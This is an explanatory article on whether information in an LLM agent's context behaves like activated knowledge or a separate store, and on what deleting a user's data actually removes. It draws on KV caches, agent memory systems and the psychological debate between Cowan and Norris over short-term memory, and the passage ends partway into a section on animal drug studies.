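# In-Context Information in AI Agents: Activated Knowledge or a Separate Store, and What Deletion Removes

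## Where an agent keeps information, and what it means to delete it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, chooses what to do next. Other software carries out those choices with tools such as a web search or a payment service, and returns the results to the model as text. Some agents run for weeks at a time and keep notes on the people they work for. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that frameworks such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent reached hundreds of thousands of deployments within months of release.

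An agent of this kind holds information in its model, in records outside the model, and in the session it is running. How the session relates to the other two is partly a theoretical question, but it matters in practice when a user asks an agent to forget something. If the agent deletes its record, the running session may still contain the information. Similarly, psychologists have long argued over whether human short-term memory is a separate store or just the active part of long-term memory.

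### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it processes them. If a model can name the capital of Mongolia without looking it up, that knowledge is stored in its weights. Using a model does not ordinarily change its weights, so anything it did not learn in training has to come from the context. The context is the text the model receives for its current computation, including the conversation, retrieved records and tool results. According to *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, the model retains nothing between requests, so the software resends the full context with every message.

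Most current language models descend from the transformer, the network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and each layer computes a new vector for the token from the output of the layer below. Tokens influence one another through a step called attention. From the current vector of token $i$, the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of token $i$ and of every token before it, and mixes their values accordingly:

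$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

The model computes the coefficients $w_{ij}$ anew for each text. They are positive and add up to 1, so the output for a token is a weighted average of its own value vector and those of earlier tokens. The tokens whose keys best match the query get the largest weights. $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector (64 in the original model), and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing so large that training stalls.

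No token draws on the tokens after it, so adding text at the end does not change the earlier keys and values. The software can save these in a KV cache and compute vectors only for the new tokens. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that its prompt cache holds these arrays of numbers, "not the tokens themselves".

Deleting the cache entries for an unwanted sentence does not remove all of its influence, because above the first layer the entries for later tokens also depend on it. In the first layer, the key and value of token $i$ come from a vector that encodes only that token and its position. But the first layer's output for token $i$ mixes in the values of tokens 1 to $i$, and the second layer computes its own keys and values from that output. From the second layer up, every cached vector is therefore a function of the whole text up to that token. In "Deliver to 12 Alder Road before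 noon", a different address would change the upper-layer vectors for "noon" but not those for "Deliver". The change may be negligible, however, and the dependence does not mean that anyone could recover the address from the vectors for "noon".

According to *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deleting an unwanted passage's entries from the cache stops new tokens from attending to the passage's own vectors, but leaves the vectors of the text that followed it unchanged. The model computed those later vectors while attending to the passage, so new tokens that attend to them can still be influenced by it.

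### External memory and summaries

A context has a maximum length, and a new session usually begins without the old one's context. External memory makes up for this with records that an agent saves outside the model, such as notes or database entries, and reads back into the context in later sessions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) formalizes this process as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In the reading step, software retrieves the records that seem relevant to the current request and inserts their text into the context. Until then, a record has no influence on what the model computes. Anthropic describes a simple version of the loop in Claude Code, where the model writes notes from a user's corrections and preferences, and the software loads them at the start of every conversation.

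*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows its scheme from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its disk. In MemGPT, the context serves as the fast memory and external databases as the disk. The model calls functions to search the databases, save to them, or rewrite a block of key facts that stays in the context. When the context is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save what it needs. When the context is full, the software evicts a batch of messages, for instance half a context's worth, and the agent continues with a summary based on those messages and the previous summary. The evicted messages remain in the message database "indefinitely", where the model can still look them up.

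An agent can recall much more when it can search its full chat history. Packer and colleagues asked agents about details from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly when it had only a summary of those sessions, and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the full history. A detail that has dropped out of the summary may therefore still be in the database, which helps the agent remember it even when the user wants it forgotten.

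*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores facts extracted from conversations. After each exchange, a language model reads the two newest messages, some earlier ones and a running summary of the conversation, and picks out facts to keep. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar records by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The model then chooses whether to add a record, update one, delete one or change nothing. It deletes a record when new information contradicts it. A variant that stores facts as a graph instead marks outdated relations as invalid and keeps them, so that the agent can reason about what used to be true. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes most work on agent memory as concerned more with writing and reading than with principled removal.

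Long sessions also need summaries. In compaction, the model writes a summary, and the software replaces the older turns of the conversation with it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes one version that runs on request and another that starts when the context reaches a set length. Recent turns can stay in the context word for word. OpenAI returns the result of compaction in encrypted form and describes it as "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer cannot read it to check whether a particular detail survived.

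### One address and the places it reaches

Yao and colleagues mention a user who withdraws consent for a home address in the middle of a session. In a hypothetical version of this case, a woman tells her agent on Monday that she lives at 12 Alder Road, and the agent saves the address. On Thursday, in a new session, she asks it to have a bookcase delivered. The agent retrieves the address, picks a nearby courier depot and drafts an order for Saturday. It also summarizes the session in its notes: "Bookcase on Saturday from the Riverside depot, ten minutes from her home." Before the order goes out, she asks the agent to forget where she lives.

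By now the address, or something that came from it, sits in all of these places:

| Place | What is there |
|---|---|
| External memory | The record "lives at 12 Alder Road", and the embedding by which the software finds it |
| Saved history | Monday's messages, if the system archives conversations as MemGPT does, and perhaps a running summary like Mem0's |
| Context of Thursday's session | The retrieved record, and every message or tool result that repeats the address |
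| Pending plan | The address in the draft order, and the choice of depot |
| Summary in the notes | "Ten minutes from her home", next to the name of the depot |
| KV cache, address tokens | Keys and values for the address itself, at every layer |
| KV cache, later tokens | Keys and values for everything after the retrieved address, which the model computed with the address in view |

The plan and the summary are derived artifacts, meaning things the agent produced after reading an item and partly because of it. A search for "Alder Road" would miss the summary because it does not contain the address, but the summary still narrows down where the woman lives. It is also a new record in external memory, so next week's session may read it.

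An agent's working state is everything the running session holds, including the context text, summaries, pending plans and KV cache. Some of it expires automatically. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a lifetime of five minutes or one hour for cached keys and values, after which the company deletes them. But the woman's address remains in the context text, so if she sends another message after the cache expires, the software sends that text again and the model recomputes the cache from it.

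The weights do not contain the address, unless a developer later trains a model on the conversation. The courier's database does not contain it yet either. If the order had already been sent, the courier would also have a copy, and no operation on the agent could remove it.

### What counts as deleting it

A deletion request can target a fact the model learned in training or one supplied during use. The woman supplied her address during use. If it had also appeared on web pages in the training data, for example because she once ran a business from home, the model might produce it even with an empty context. Removing it from the model would require unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the specified data.

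The weights contain no separate record to delete, because each weight takes part in many computations. Most unlearning methods only approximate deletion, and Yao and colleagues note that the approximation is hard to verify. A session, by contrast, is a series of steps that software can log and rerun, so in principle it can compute exactly what the agent's state would have been without the address. Some requests involve both kinds of deletion. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on medical agents, treats them as a single problem, because a patient's data can be in the weights and in external memory at once, and data left in one may restore what was deleted from the other.

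People also mean different things when they call a deletion successful. They may mean only that the record is gone, so that a search of external memory finds nothing. They may mean that the agent no longer says the address, however it is asked. Or they may mean that the agent behaves as if it had never known the address. A deletion can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. An agent told never to mention Alder Road may keep quiet while the record is still intact. Deleting the record may not stop the agent from repeating the address if it is still in the agent's context. Even an agent that never says the address might still suggest pharmacies near it.

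Yao and colleagues turn the most demanding of these results into a definition. Let $R_T$ be the agent's state after $T$ steps and $z$ the item to forget. Let $R_T^{-z}$ be the state of a twin that went through the same session without ever receiving $z$. A deletion operation $U$ is exact if

$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}.$$

When the model picks its words partly at random, this definition, called the counterfactual standard, instead requires that the agent's future behavior and the twin's differ in distribution by no more than a small $\varepsilon$. The standard also forbids deleting too much. The twin retains the information about the bookcase, so an agent that has lost all of Thursday fails the test, as does one that still has the address. One weakness of the standard is that a twin without the address would have had to ask for it, which would have changed the woman's later messages. Yao and colleagues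 hold the later inputs fixed and list this among the limits of their guarantee.

Wang and colleagues set four conditions for deletion instead. The agent must not reveal the information under adaptive questioning, its memory must contain nothing derived from the information, it must be unable to write the information back, and it must remain useful for everything else. These conditions require much more than deleting a record. Still, an agent could arguably meet all four while routing parcels using an address that remains in its running session, unless making choices that give away the address counts as revealing it.

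Two views of human short-term memory lead to different expectations about whether deleting an agent's stored record leaves anything behind in the session. The psychologist Nelson Cowan defends the unitary view, in which short-term memory is the currently activated part of long-term memory. Dennis Norris defends the separate-store view, in which short-term memory holds its own representations. If an agent's working state is only the stored item in an active condition, deleting the item should suffice, because nothing would remain to be active. If the working state is a copy, it should outlast the original, which is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that deleting the record left leakage from the running session unchanged. Experimenters can delete a chosen record from an agent mid-session and see what remains, which they cannot do with a person's long-term memories.

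The way engineers build these systems doesn't by itself settle whether in-context information is activated knowledge or a separate store. Surveys such as *Learning to Remember* (2026) treat external stores, KV-cache memory and weight-level memory as separate kinds, but this classifies mechanisms and leaves open what the context contributes when a model already knows the information. The address on Alder Road favors the separate-store view from the start because it reaches the session as copied text. But the model already has the capital of Mongolia in its weights, and a mention of Mongolia in the context may only activate that knowledge.

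## The view that human short-term memory is activated long-term memory

People use short-term memory to hold something for a few seconds, such as a phone number they are about to dial. According to the unitary view, the number's digits are already in long-term memory and are briefly easier to retrieve than most other things stored there.

According to *The Relation Between Attention and Memory* (Cowan, Bao and colleagues, 2023), Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first laboratory of experimental psychology in the nineteenth century, already had a theory of this kind. In the 1960s, Arthur Melton argued that one system could explain memory over both seconds and days, because the same principles of interference seemed to apply to both.

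Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, whom textbooks usually credit with the opposing view, never ruled out the unitary view. Their diagrams show short-term and long-term memory as separate boxes, but Shiffrin and Atkinson (1969) wrote that the boxes could stand for separate brain structures, or that the short-term store could be a temporary activation of information in the long-term store. They repeated the point in *The Control of Short-Term Memory* (1971), even though that article opens by dividing memory into two components. By 1975 Shiffrin had dropped the idea of separate structures and wrote that "STS is the activated subset of LTS", meaning the short-term and long-term stores. Norris (2017), in *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different*, quotes these passages but doubts that they matter much, since nothing else in the theories seems to depend on them. Nelson Cowan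 began to develop the activation idea in 1988, and much of his work depends on it.

### Cowan's embedded-processes model

Cowan (1993), in *Activation, attention, and short-term memory*, starts from a confusion over terms. Some psychologists used "short-term memory" for whatever part of long-term memory is currently active, and others used it for whatever a person is attending to. These can't be the same thing if a memory can be active outside awareness, and experiments suggest that it can. For example, a word that appears too briefly for anyone to notice can still make a related word easier to retrieve. Cowan therefore placed one inside the other. If $L$ is everything in long-term memory, $A$ is the part that is currently active and $F$ is the focus of attention, then

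$$F \subseteq A \subseteq L.$$

Suppose someone hears the word "piano" while reading. The sound activates features already in the listener's long-term memory, such as the speech sounds, the word and perhaps its meaning. If the listener pays no attention, these features generally become inactive again in less than a minute, and similar sounds can interfere with them sooner. If the listener does pay attention, "piano" enters the focus of attention, which is limited not by time but by number, to about three to five chunks. A chunk is anything the person treats as one unit, such as the letters "FBI".

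People partly control their focus of attention, but a sudden or meaningful event can also capture it. In his 1999 chapter *An Embedded-Processes Model of Working Memory*, Cowan adds that an unchanging stimulus, such as the hum of a fan, keeps activating some features in memory after the person has stopped noticing it.

Cowan's evidence for separating activation from attention includes an experiment he ran with two colleagues. Participants read a novel in a whisper while ignoring syllables in their headphones. About nine times an hour, they stopped at a signal and tried to identify the last syllable. They did much worse when it had come 10 seconds earlier than when it had come 1 second earlier. In another version, participants also had to press a button whenever they heard one particular syllable. They caught only about 60% of these, but they forgot very little over 10 seconds. Even divided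 attention therefore made a large difference to how long participants remembered a syllable. However, the experiment does not show that the syllables were in long-term memory, because attention could have helped copy them into a separate store.

The main rival to Cowan's model, by Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, has separate short-term stores for speech and visual material. Cowan prefers a single medium that holds many kinds of features. Spoken words interfere more with other spoken words than with pictures, which he explains by the features that spoken words share. Cowan and colleagues concede that behavioral experiments do not distinguish very well between these accounts.

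### Oberauer's three states

Theorists also disagree about how much the focus of attention can hold. Cowan put the limit at about four chunks and Brian McElree at one. Klaus Oberauer combined their views by distinguishing three states in which working memory can hold a representation. ("Working memory" often means short-term storage together with the processes that use it, though Cowan makes no distinction between the two.)

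Keeping score for three card players illustrates the states. The score the scorekeeper is updating is in the focus of attention. The other two are in what Oberauer calls the region of direct access, where the scorekeeper can get at them immediately. The totals from the previous game are in the activated part of long-term memory, outside the central part of working memory but easy to bring back into it.

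The scorekeeper must also remember which score belongs to whom, which requires binding. In Oberauer's theory, this happens in the region of direct access, which can temporarily link almost any content to any context. His theory therefore relies on more than activation, and Norris finds it unclear whether the region is part of long-term memory. In their handbook chapter *Working Memory*, Postle and Oberauer (2024) describe the contents of working memory as coming from long-term memory or from something the person has just perceived, which leaves room for contents that long-term memory did not supply.

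### New records within seconds

Activation alone cannot explain how people remember something new. Everyone has the digits 0 to 9 in long-term memory, but not their order in a number they have never seen before. Cowan accepts this, but answered in a 2019 paper that people learn new arrangements quickly enough to have them in long-term memory by the time they need them. He traces this idea to his 1999 chapter, whereas *Even an Activated Long-Term Memory System Still Needs a Separate Short-Term Store* (Norris, 2019) treats it as an addition to the theory.

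Rapid learning begins when several things are in the focus of attention together. In an example from Cowan and colleagues, someone who thinks of "green" and "ice" at the same time can bind them into a new idea, green ice, which the brain stores as a new long-term record. Because the record is new, it is still active, so the person can use it seconds later, even after attention has moved on. In an experiment, this would all happen within a single trial. The learning may be imperfect, and whether the person can retrieve the record later depends on interference and the available cues.

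Cowan also describes the focus as holding a structured set of pointers to active records. A pointer gives the location of something without containing it, as a call number does for a library book. To learn the digits 739482, for instance, a person might memorize 739, then 48, then the link between them, and then add the 2. Each step leaves a record that the next step can use.

Rapid learning has become more important to the theory over time. Cowan once thought that people could remember only a few items because the focus of attention could hold only a few at once. He and his colleagues now suggest that the limit may depend on how well people use a brief moment of attention to store the items in a memorable form, which frees the focus for something else. If so, short-term memory relies heavily on new long-term records.

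There is some evidence that people do form long-term records this fast. In a 1962 experiment by Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood, participants could recall three consonants after 18 seconds of distraction on the first few trials, but not on later ones. They may still have had the earlier consonants in memory, which interfered with recalling the new ones.

After surgeons removed much of his temporal lobes, the patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories of events, and he also had trouble combining familiar words in new ways. When a researcher asked him to describe a picture of a street scene using "first", "cross" and "before", he said, "Before at first you cross across." This would make sense if people need the same brain system to combine elements and to remember the combination later. Cowan cited a study of similar patients who struggled to work out what pronouns referred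 to, but Norris answered that the damaged region might also serve a separate short-term store. More generally, Norris objects that a system able to build these new records is itself a short-term store.

### Familiar words are easier to recall

If short-term memory is activated long-term memory, people should do better with material they already know, and they do. They recall real words better than nonsense words, common words better than rare ones, concrete words better than abstract ones, and words that form a sentence better than words that don't. In a 1991 study by Charles Hulme and colleagues, people who could pronounce a set of items faster also recalled more of them, whether the items were words or nonsense words. But at the same speaking rate, they recalled more words than nonsense words, so pronunciation speed could not explain the whole advantage of real words.

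Practice can greatly increase the effect. Campitelli (2015), in *Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores*, describes two students whom William Chase and Anders Ericsson trained to repeat lists of more than 80 digits, up from about seven. Both were athletes, and they remembered groups of digits as running times. In the same way, someone today could remember 9-5-8 as Usain Bolt's 100-meter record of 9.58 seconds. Campitelli thinks this result should have refuted theories with a fixed short-term store, but Chase and Ericsson kept the store and argued that experts use long-term memory to get around its limits.

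The advantage of familiar words is also compatible with a separate short-term store. If a person's short-term trace of "piano" has partly faded, knowing the word helps them fill in what is missing. Psychologists call this reconstruction redintegration. On this account, long-term memory helps people repair the trace at recall but does not hold it in the meantime. This fits the finding that familiarity and meaning usually affect which words people recall, but not whether they get the order right.

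At least one experiment is an exception. Daniel Acheson and colleagues had people remember a list while doing a second task. People made more mistakes in the order of the list when the second task involved thinking about the meaning of pictures than when it only involved judging the pictures' orientation. The effect was larger for words than for nonsense words. Acheson's team concluded that active word meanings had been helping to maintain the list. Norris thinks redintegration could still explain the result, because people might use long-term knowledge to reconstruct order as well.

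Results like these once seemed to favor the unitary view. But according to *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a 2024 review from Baddeley and Hitch's side of the debate, all the main theories now include both help and interference from long-term memory. So the advantage of familiar words is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

### Decoding an 11-second delay

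Brain imaging seemed to offer a more direct test. In *Temporary Activation of Long-Term Memory Supports Working Memory* (2008), Lewis-Peacock and Postle tested whether the brain activity that occurs when people draw on long-term memory returns when they hold the same things in mind for a few seconds.

The researchers first scanned ten people while they looked at 90 pictures of famous people, famous places and common objects. For each picture, the participants made a judgment that drew on what they already knew, such as how much they liked the actor John Wayne. The researchers then trained a classifier, a small neural network, to identify from the brain scans which of the three categories a participant was judging. Outside the scanner, the participants memorized six pairs of pictures. Back in the scanner, they saw one picture for a second, waited 11 seconds and then had to say whether the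 next picture was its partner.

If John Wayne's partner was Vatican City, a participant might spend the delay thinking of either one, but had no reason to think of an object. Eight participants chose their own strategy. Over the whole delay, their brain activity resembled the patterns for the two relevant categories more than the pattern for the irrelevant one. Toward the end, it looked more like the pattern for the expected partner's category. The researchers told the other two participants to think of the partner throughout, and the classifier detected this, which suggested that the method worked.

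Lewis-Peacock and Postle also analyzed the prefrontal cortex separately, because some theories place the short-term stores there. Activity in this region distinguished the categories during the judgment task, but the classifier could not decode them from its activity during the delay. They concluded that reactivated long-term memories can support short-term retention, though they did not rule out that a specialized system also contributes.

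Norris objects that activity during a delay may not be what stores the item. People cannot switch off long-term memory, so even with a separate store, thinking about John Wayne would activate what they know about him. Treating that activity as the cause of remembering commits what Baddeley calls the correlational fallacy. The classifier had also learned only to recognize categories, so it would have missed a participant silently repeating "John Wayne". Norris adds that holding one familiar item is one of the few tasks people might manage by activation alone, so success at it is little evidence about harder tasks. Participants also had to recall a learned partner, which made some long-term activity likely under either theory.

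In his 2019 paper, Cowan answered that scientists should prefer the simplest theory that accounts for all the evidence, including correlations. He also pointed to experiments with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which can test causes because the magnetic pulses change brain activity. Norris replied that a theory with fewer stores is not necessarily simpler if it needs extra assumptions to make up for the missing ones.

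Chai, Abd Hamid and Abdullah (2018), in *Working Memory From the Psychological and Neurosciences Perspectives*, describe a stimulation experiment in which a pulse reactivated an item that participants were remembering but not attending to. They take this as support for Cowan, because the item had apparently been in a latent state from which it could return to awareness. But a separate store could also hold items in a latent state, so we can't tell from this result which kind of store held the item.

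Latent items also make "activated" harder to define. Postle and Lewis-Peacock (2011), in *Long-term memory supports the retention, preservation, and prioritization of short-term memory*, report that when people stopped attending to an item, its decodable brain activity fell to baseline, yet they still remembered it. When they attended to it again, the activity returned. Postle and Lewis-Peacock concluded that theorists needed to rethink activation, and that their own earlier method may have been detecting attention rather than storage.

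This is less of a problem for Cowan than it may seem, because in 1993 he had already defined activation by its effects on behavior and warned that it might not mean more neural activity. By 2019 he was describing it as the degree to which a memory is available for retrieval. That definition is compatible with silent storage, but Norris considers it circular. If we know that a memory is active only because someone can retrieve it, activation does not explain the retrieval.

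### What should happen when a record disappears

Some predictions about the effects of deletion follow from these theories, although psychologists did not design them for that purpose. In the pure form of the unitary view, a record $z$ that disappears from $L$ cannot remain in $A$ or $F$, because both are subsets of $L$.

In Cowan's version of the view, attending to $z$ may have created a new record, $n$, that combines $z$ with something else. Deleting $z$ would not delete $n$, but $n$ would preserve the relevant part of $z$ only if it contained a copy. If $n$ had only a pointer to $z$, the person might remember that a list had a third word but not what the word was. It is hard to say which of these Cowan would expect, because he has described the system in words and not as a working computational model.

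We can treat the agent's external memory as long-term memory in the case of the woman who asked her agent to forget 12 Alder Road. The address record is then $z$, and the agent's note about the depot near her home is $n$. Cowan's view predicts that deleting the address and every record the agent had made from it would leave nothing about the address in the running session, whereas a separate store could still hold it.

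## The view that human short-term memory is a separate store

Most psychologists have accepted for more than a century that short-term memory is a separate store. The best-known version of this view is Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model.

### Baddeley and Hitch's model

The model consists of two stores and a control system, the central executive, which directs attention. One store, the phonological loop, holds speech sounds for a few seconds, and people can renew them by repeating them silently. For example, someone who reads a phone number off a screen turns it into speech sounds and repeats them silently until they finish dialing. The other store, the visuospatial sketchpad, holds information about what things look like and where they are.

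Baddeley and Hitch gave people letters or digits to remember, had them do a reasoning or comprehension task, and then asked them to recall the letters or digits. According to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, remembering three items had no effect on reasoning or comprehension, and those tasks had no effect on memory for the items. If memory and reasoning used the same system, doing both at once should have made people worse at one or the other.

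People's mistakes suggest that the verbal store holds sounds. When people recall words after a few seconds, they mostly confuse those that sound alike, while after longer intervals they tend to confuse those with similar meanings. If they read the words while saying something irrelevant aloud, they stop confusing words that sound alike, presumably because they can't turn the print into speech. Norris considers this the strongest behavioral evidence for a distinct store. *The phonological store of working memory*, a 2024 critique, instead attributes the main findings to the way people perceive and articulate speech.

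In 2000 Baddeley added an episodic buffer, which combines material from the two stores with material from long-term memory. He did so partly because the patient P.V. could repeat only one unrelated spoken word but up to five words when they formed a sentence. In 2026 Allen, Baddeley and Hitch renamed the episodic buffer the awareness buffer in *Awareness as the heart of working memory*.

### Why activation cannot record 1, 3, 1

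According to Norris (2017), any short-term memory must hold material the person has never met before, hold several tokens of one type, and record bindings. He argues that activating existing long-term memories does none of these things.

Most people can repeat the nonsense word "blontestaping" after hearing it once. Their long-term memory can't contain the whole word, though it may contain its syllables. In *Attentional Refreshing in the Absence of Long-Term Memory Content*, Labaronne, Jarjat and Plancher (2023) had people remember real or invented words while judging whether digits were odd or even. In a pilot experiment, people recalled 83% of the real words and 57% of the invented ones. But in the two main experiments, a more demanding digit task did not affect the two kinds of word differently, which suggests that people maintain new words in much the same way as familiar ones. Labaronne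 and colleagues concluded that people can use attention to keep an item in mind whether or not long-term memory contains it.

The sequence 1, 3, 1 contains two types of digit but three tokens, because "1" occurs twice. If long-term memory has one representation of each digit, and remembering a digit means activating its representation, then 1, 3, 1 leaves the representations of "1" and "3" active, just as 3, 1 would. If activation adds up, so that "1" has two units of activation and "3" has one, the list must contain two 1s and one 3, but it could still be 1, 1, 3 or 3, 1, 1.

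To preserve the order, activation would have to depend on position too. Suppose the first digit adds three units to its representation, the second adds two and the third adds one:

| List | Activation of "1" | Activation of "3" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last two lists now look the same. Adding four, two and one units instead would give every three-digit list of 1s and 3s its own pattern. But the levels would have to be precise, and recalling the list would require a process that used the scheme to work backward from levels to positions, which would be something more than activation. Norris asks whether activation could reliably distinguish the word lists "buffalo cowboy cowboy buffalo" and "cowboy buffalo buffalo cowboy". Long-term memory could avoid the problem by keeping many copies of every word, but he considers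 this grossly inefficient.

Neil Burgess and Hitch built a computer model that remembers such lists by connecting items to positions. A pattern of activity that stands for the current position, $p$, changes slightly with each new item, and the network links the item to the pattern. For 1, 3, 1 it forms the links

$$p_1 \to 1, \qquad p_2 \to 3, \qquad p_3 \to 1.$$

To recall the list, the network replays the position patterns in order, and each retrieves the digit linked to it. The list can include "1" twice with only one representation of "1", because two positions can link to it. The links store the list, so the digits don't need to stay active until recall. Norris argues that this linking mechanism is a short-term store, even if the digits are in long-term memory.

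Linking a digit to a position is a simple case of binding. Norris's example of a harder one is the sentence "The young boy saw the boy who was singing." A listener has to remember which of the two boys was young and which was singing. Associations between pairs aren't enough, because associating A with B, B with C, and C with A gives the same result as learning the single group ABC. Norris solves this by using variables that can take any content, such as $x = (A, B)$ and $y = (B, C)$, which keep the pairs apart.

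The same need arises in vision. In a common test, people see several colored squares and later say whether one of them has changed color. Other squares may have the same color as that one, so people must remember which color was where.

Temporary bindings can also contradict what a person has already learned. *Working Memory and Attention* describes an experiment in which people learned the colors of 120 everyday objects, then had to briefly remember three objects and their colors. The learned color helped when an object appeared in it, and did not interfere when the object appeared in a new color. Apparently people drew on long-term memory only when their working memory of the color was poor. A separate store that held the new color would easily explain this. Cowan could answer that the new color was in a new long-term record, which was more active than the old one.

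### Copies and pointers

A separate short-term store could hold copies of long-term records or pointers to them. With pointers, the list 1, 3, 1 needs three pointers, two of which lead to the same record. Norris compares these two options to the way programming languages handle data. In C, the instruction `a = b` copies the data in `b`, while in Python it makes `a` refer to the same data. Programs using either method can produce the same output, and similarly, people's behavior may not reveal which method the brain uses.

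Norris thinks the brain probably uses pointers at some level, but that many of them would lead to material inside a specialized short-term store, because a pointer needs more space when it has more possible targets. An 8-bit pointer can pick out any of 256 items, more than enough for the speech sounds of a language. If a pointer needed 32 bits to pick out anything in long-term memory, a 32-bit store could hold four speech sounds but only one pointer to long-term memory. A specialized store would therefore be efficient, though the brain may not have evolved the most efficient design.

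Whether a short-term store holds copies or pointers may matter more for deletion than the number of stores. If a person's short-term store held only a pointer to a long-term record, the person would lose the item if that record disappeared. Similarly, if an agent's context contained only the number of a database entry, deleting the entry would make the number useless to the agent.

### Cowan's answer and Norris's reply

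Cowan answered in 2019 that rapid learning creates the new records that activation alone can't. Long-term memory can record that a person met the same friend twice in one day, so in principle it can also record that "1" occurred twice in a list.

Norris replied that activated long-term memory "needs more than go-faster stripes". He argued that however quickly people learn a new arrangement, something must represent it first, because long-term memory does not yet contain it. In Cowan's theory, the focus of attention represents it with a structured set of pointers, which Norris would call a short-term store. Cowan had also suggested that an existing model of short-term memory could serve as the "front end" of long-term learning. Norris called this "simply an exercise in relabeling", because it kept the store and changed its name.

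Much of this dispute seems to be about words. Both men think people need some mechanism for building new arrangements, and that long-term learning begins at once. Norris points out that people get better at recalling a list when it is repeated, which would be impossible if the first presentation left no lasting trace. He also says that calling a system of pointers a "store" is his own preference, and that the Burgess and Hitch model would work the same way if its digits were in long-term memory. Allen and colleagues, from Baddeley's side of the debate, report that they once treated the episodic buffer as equivalent to the focus of attention. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* finds "more similarities than differences" among the current models.

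But the theories still differ about where an arrangement is held once a person stops attending to it. According to Cowan, it is held in a new long-term record, so people who can't form such records should soon lose it. If there is a separate store, the arrangement could remain there for a while without any long-term record. Brain damage could also destroy that store while leaving most long-term memory intact. Norris adds that computer models with a short-term store reproduce many of the errors people make, whereas Cowan's theory has no such model to test.

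### Patients who have lost one kind of memory

Surgeons removed a tumor from the left side of J.B.'s brain when she was 24. At first she could hardly speak or understand speech, but she recovered well. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* reports that she could still repeat only two or three items in order, although her intelligence, speech and verbal long-term memory were normal. According to Norris, patients like her typically have a limit of two to four items.

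These patients can usually learn to associate familiar words, but they have trouble learning new ones. This makes sense if people have to hold the sounds of a new word in order while they learn it. Daniel Ruchkin and colleagues suggested the reverse, that the patients do badly on short-term tests because they can't form long-term records of new sounds. Norris answers that the patients struggle even with familiar digits, which are already in their long-term memory and which they should be able to activate. This reply works well against a theory based on activation alone, but less well against Cowan's rapid learning, because the order of the digits is new and a patient might be unable to learn it quickly.

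Critics have also questioned the evidence from the patients. Researchers had identified only about 20 by 2019, and some psychologists suspected that these patients' brains had processed language unusually even before the damage. Cowan and others suggested that the patients might have subtle problems with perceiving, understanding or producing words, which earlier tests had missed.

In *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) tested these objections in nine patients with poor verbal short-term memory. All were right-handed, and nothing in their histories suggested unusual language processing. They could name pictures, recognize real words and match words to pictures about as well as healthy people, though two named 18 of 20 pictures, below the normal range of 19 to 20. The patients correctly repeated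 an average of 24 out of 60 lists of digits, compared with 55 for healthy people. Eight also took a test of long-term memory for words, and seven performed normally.

A tenth patient, H.S., had the opposite problem. She named only 10 of the 20 pictures and often misunderstood words, yet she repeated 39 of the digit lists. If problems with individual words caused poor short-term memory, she should have repeated fewer lists than the other nine. Bormann and colleagues conclude that hidden language problems can't explain the disorder.

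This is strong evidence against Cowan's explanation, but it depends heavily on H.S. Her score was well below normal, and the best of the nine other patients scored nearly as high, with 35 lists. The comparison also separates short-term memory from the processing of words, which is only one part of long-term memory. Bormann and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't single out one model of short-term memory.

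Alternatively, the patients may have lost the ability to rehearse. *The phonological store of working memory* notes that they perform much like healthy people who have to keep talking while they remember a list. The location of the damage doesn't settle the matter. In *Lesions that do or do not impair digit span*, a study of 816 stroke survivors, 222 had trouble repeating digits, including 39 who could name pictures and understand spoken words normally. The researchers linked these problems to five small regions of the left hemisphere, but some people had no lasting difficulty even with one or more of those regions completely destroyed.

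Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes, deep in the sides of the brain, show the reverse pattern. They have great difficulty forming long-term memories but can repeat a short list about as well as healthy people. The main objection to this evidence is that they do badly on some short-term tests. Norris cites a later review which found that they do badly only when the list is too long for short-term memory alone, and healthy people also use long-term memory.

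These patients seem to be a problem for Cowan, because people who can't form long-term records shouldn't be able to rely on rapid learning. He suggests that a short list needs the focus of attention only once, whereas a longer one requires alternating between attention and learning, which the damage may prevent. But if the focus can hold a short list in order without a long-term record, it does what Norris says a short-term store does.

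### Drugs that blocked short-term memory in rats

Researchers can interfere with memory more selectively in animals. Many drugs leave early memory intact and prevent later memory, but a drug could do this by stopping a single memory from maturing, so the result doesn't show that there are two systems. It is more informative when an animal fails an early test and passes a later one, because the later memory can't have depended on success at the earlier stage.

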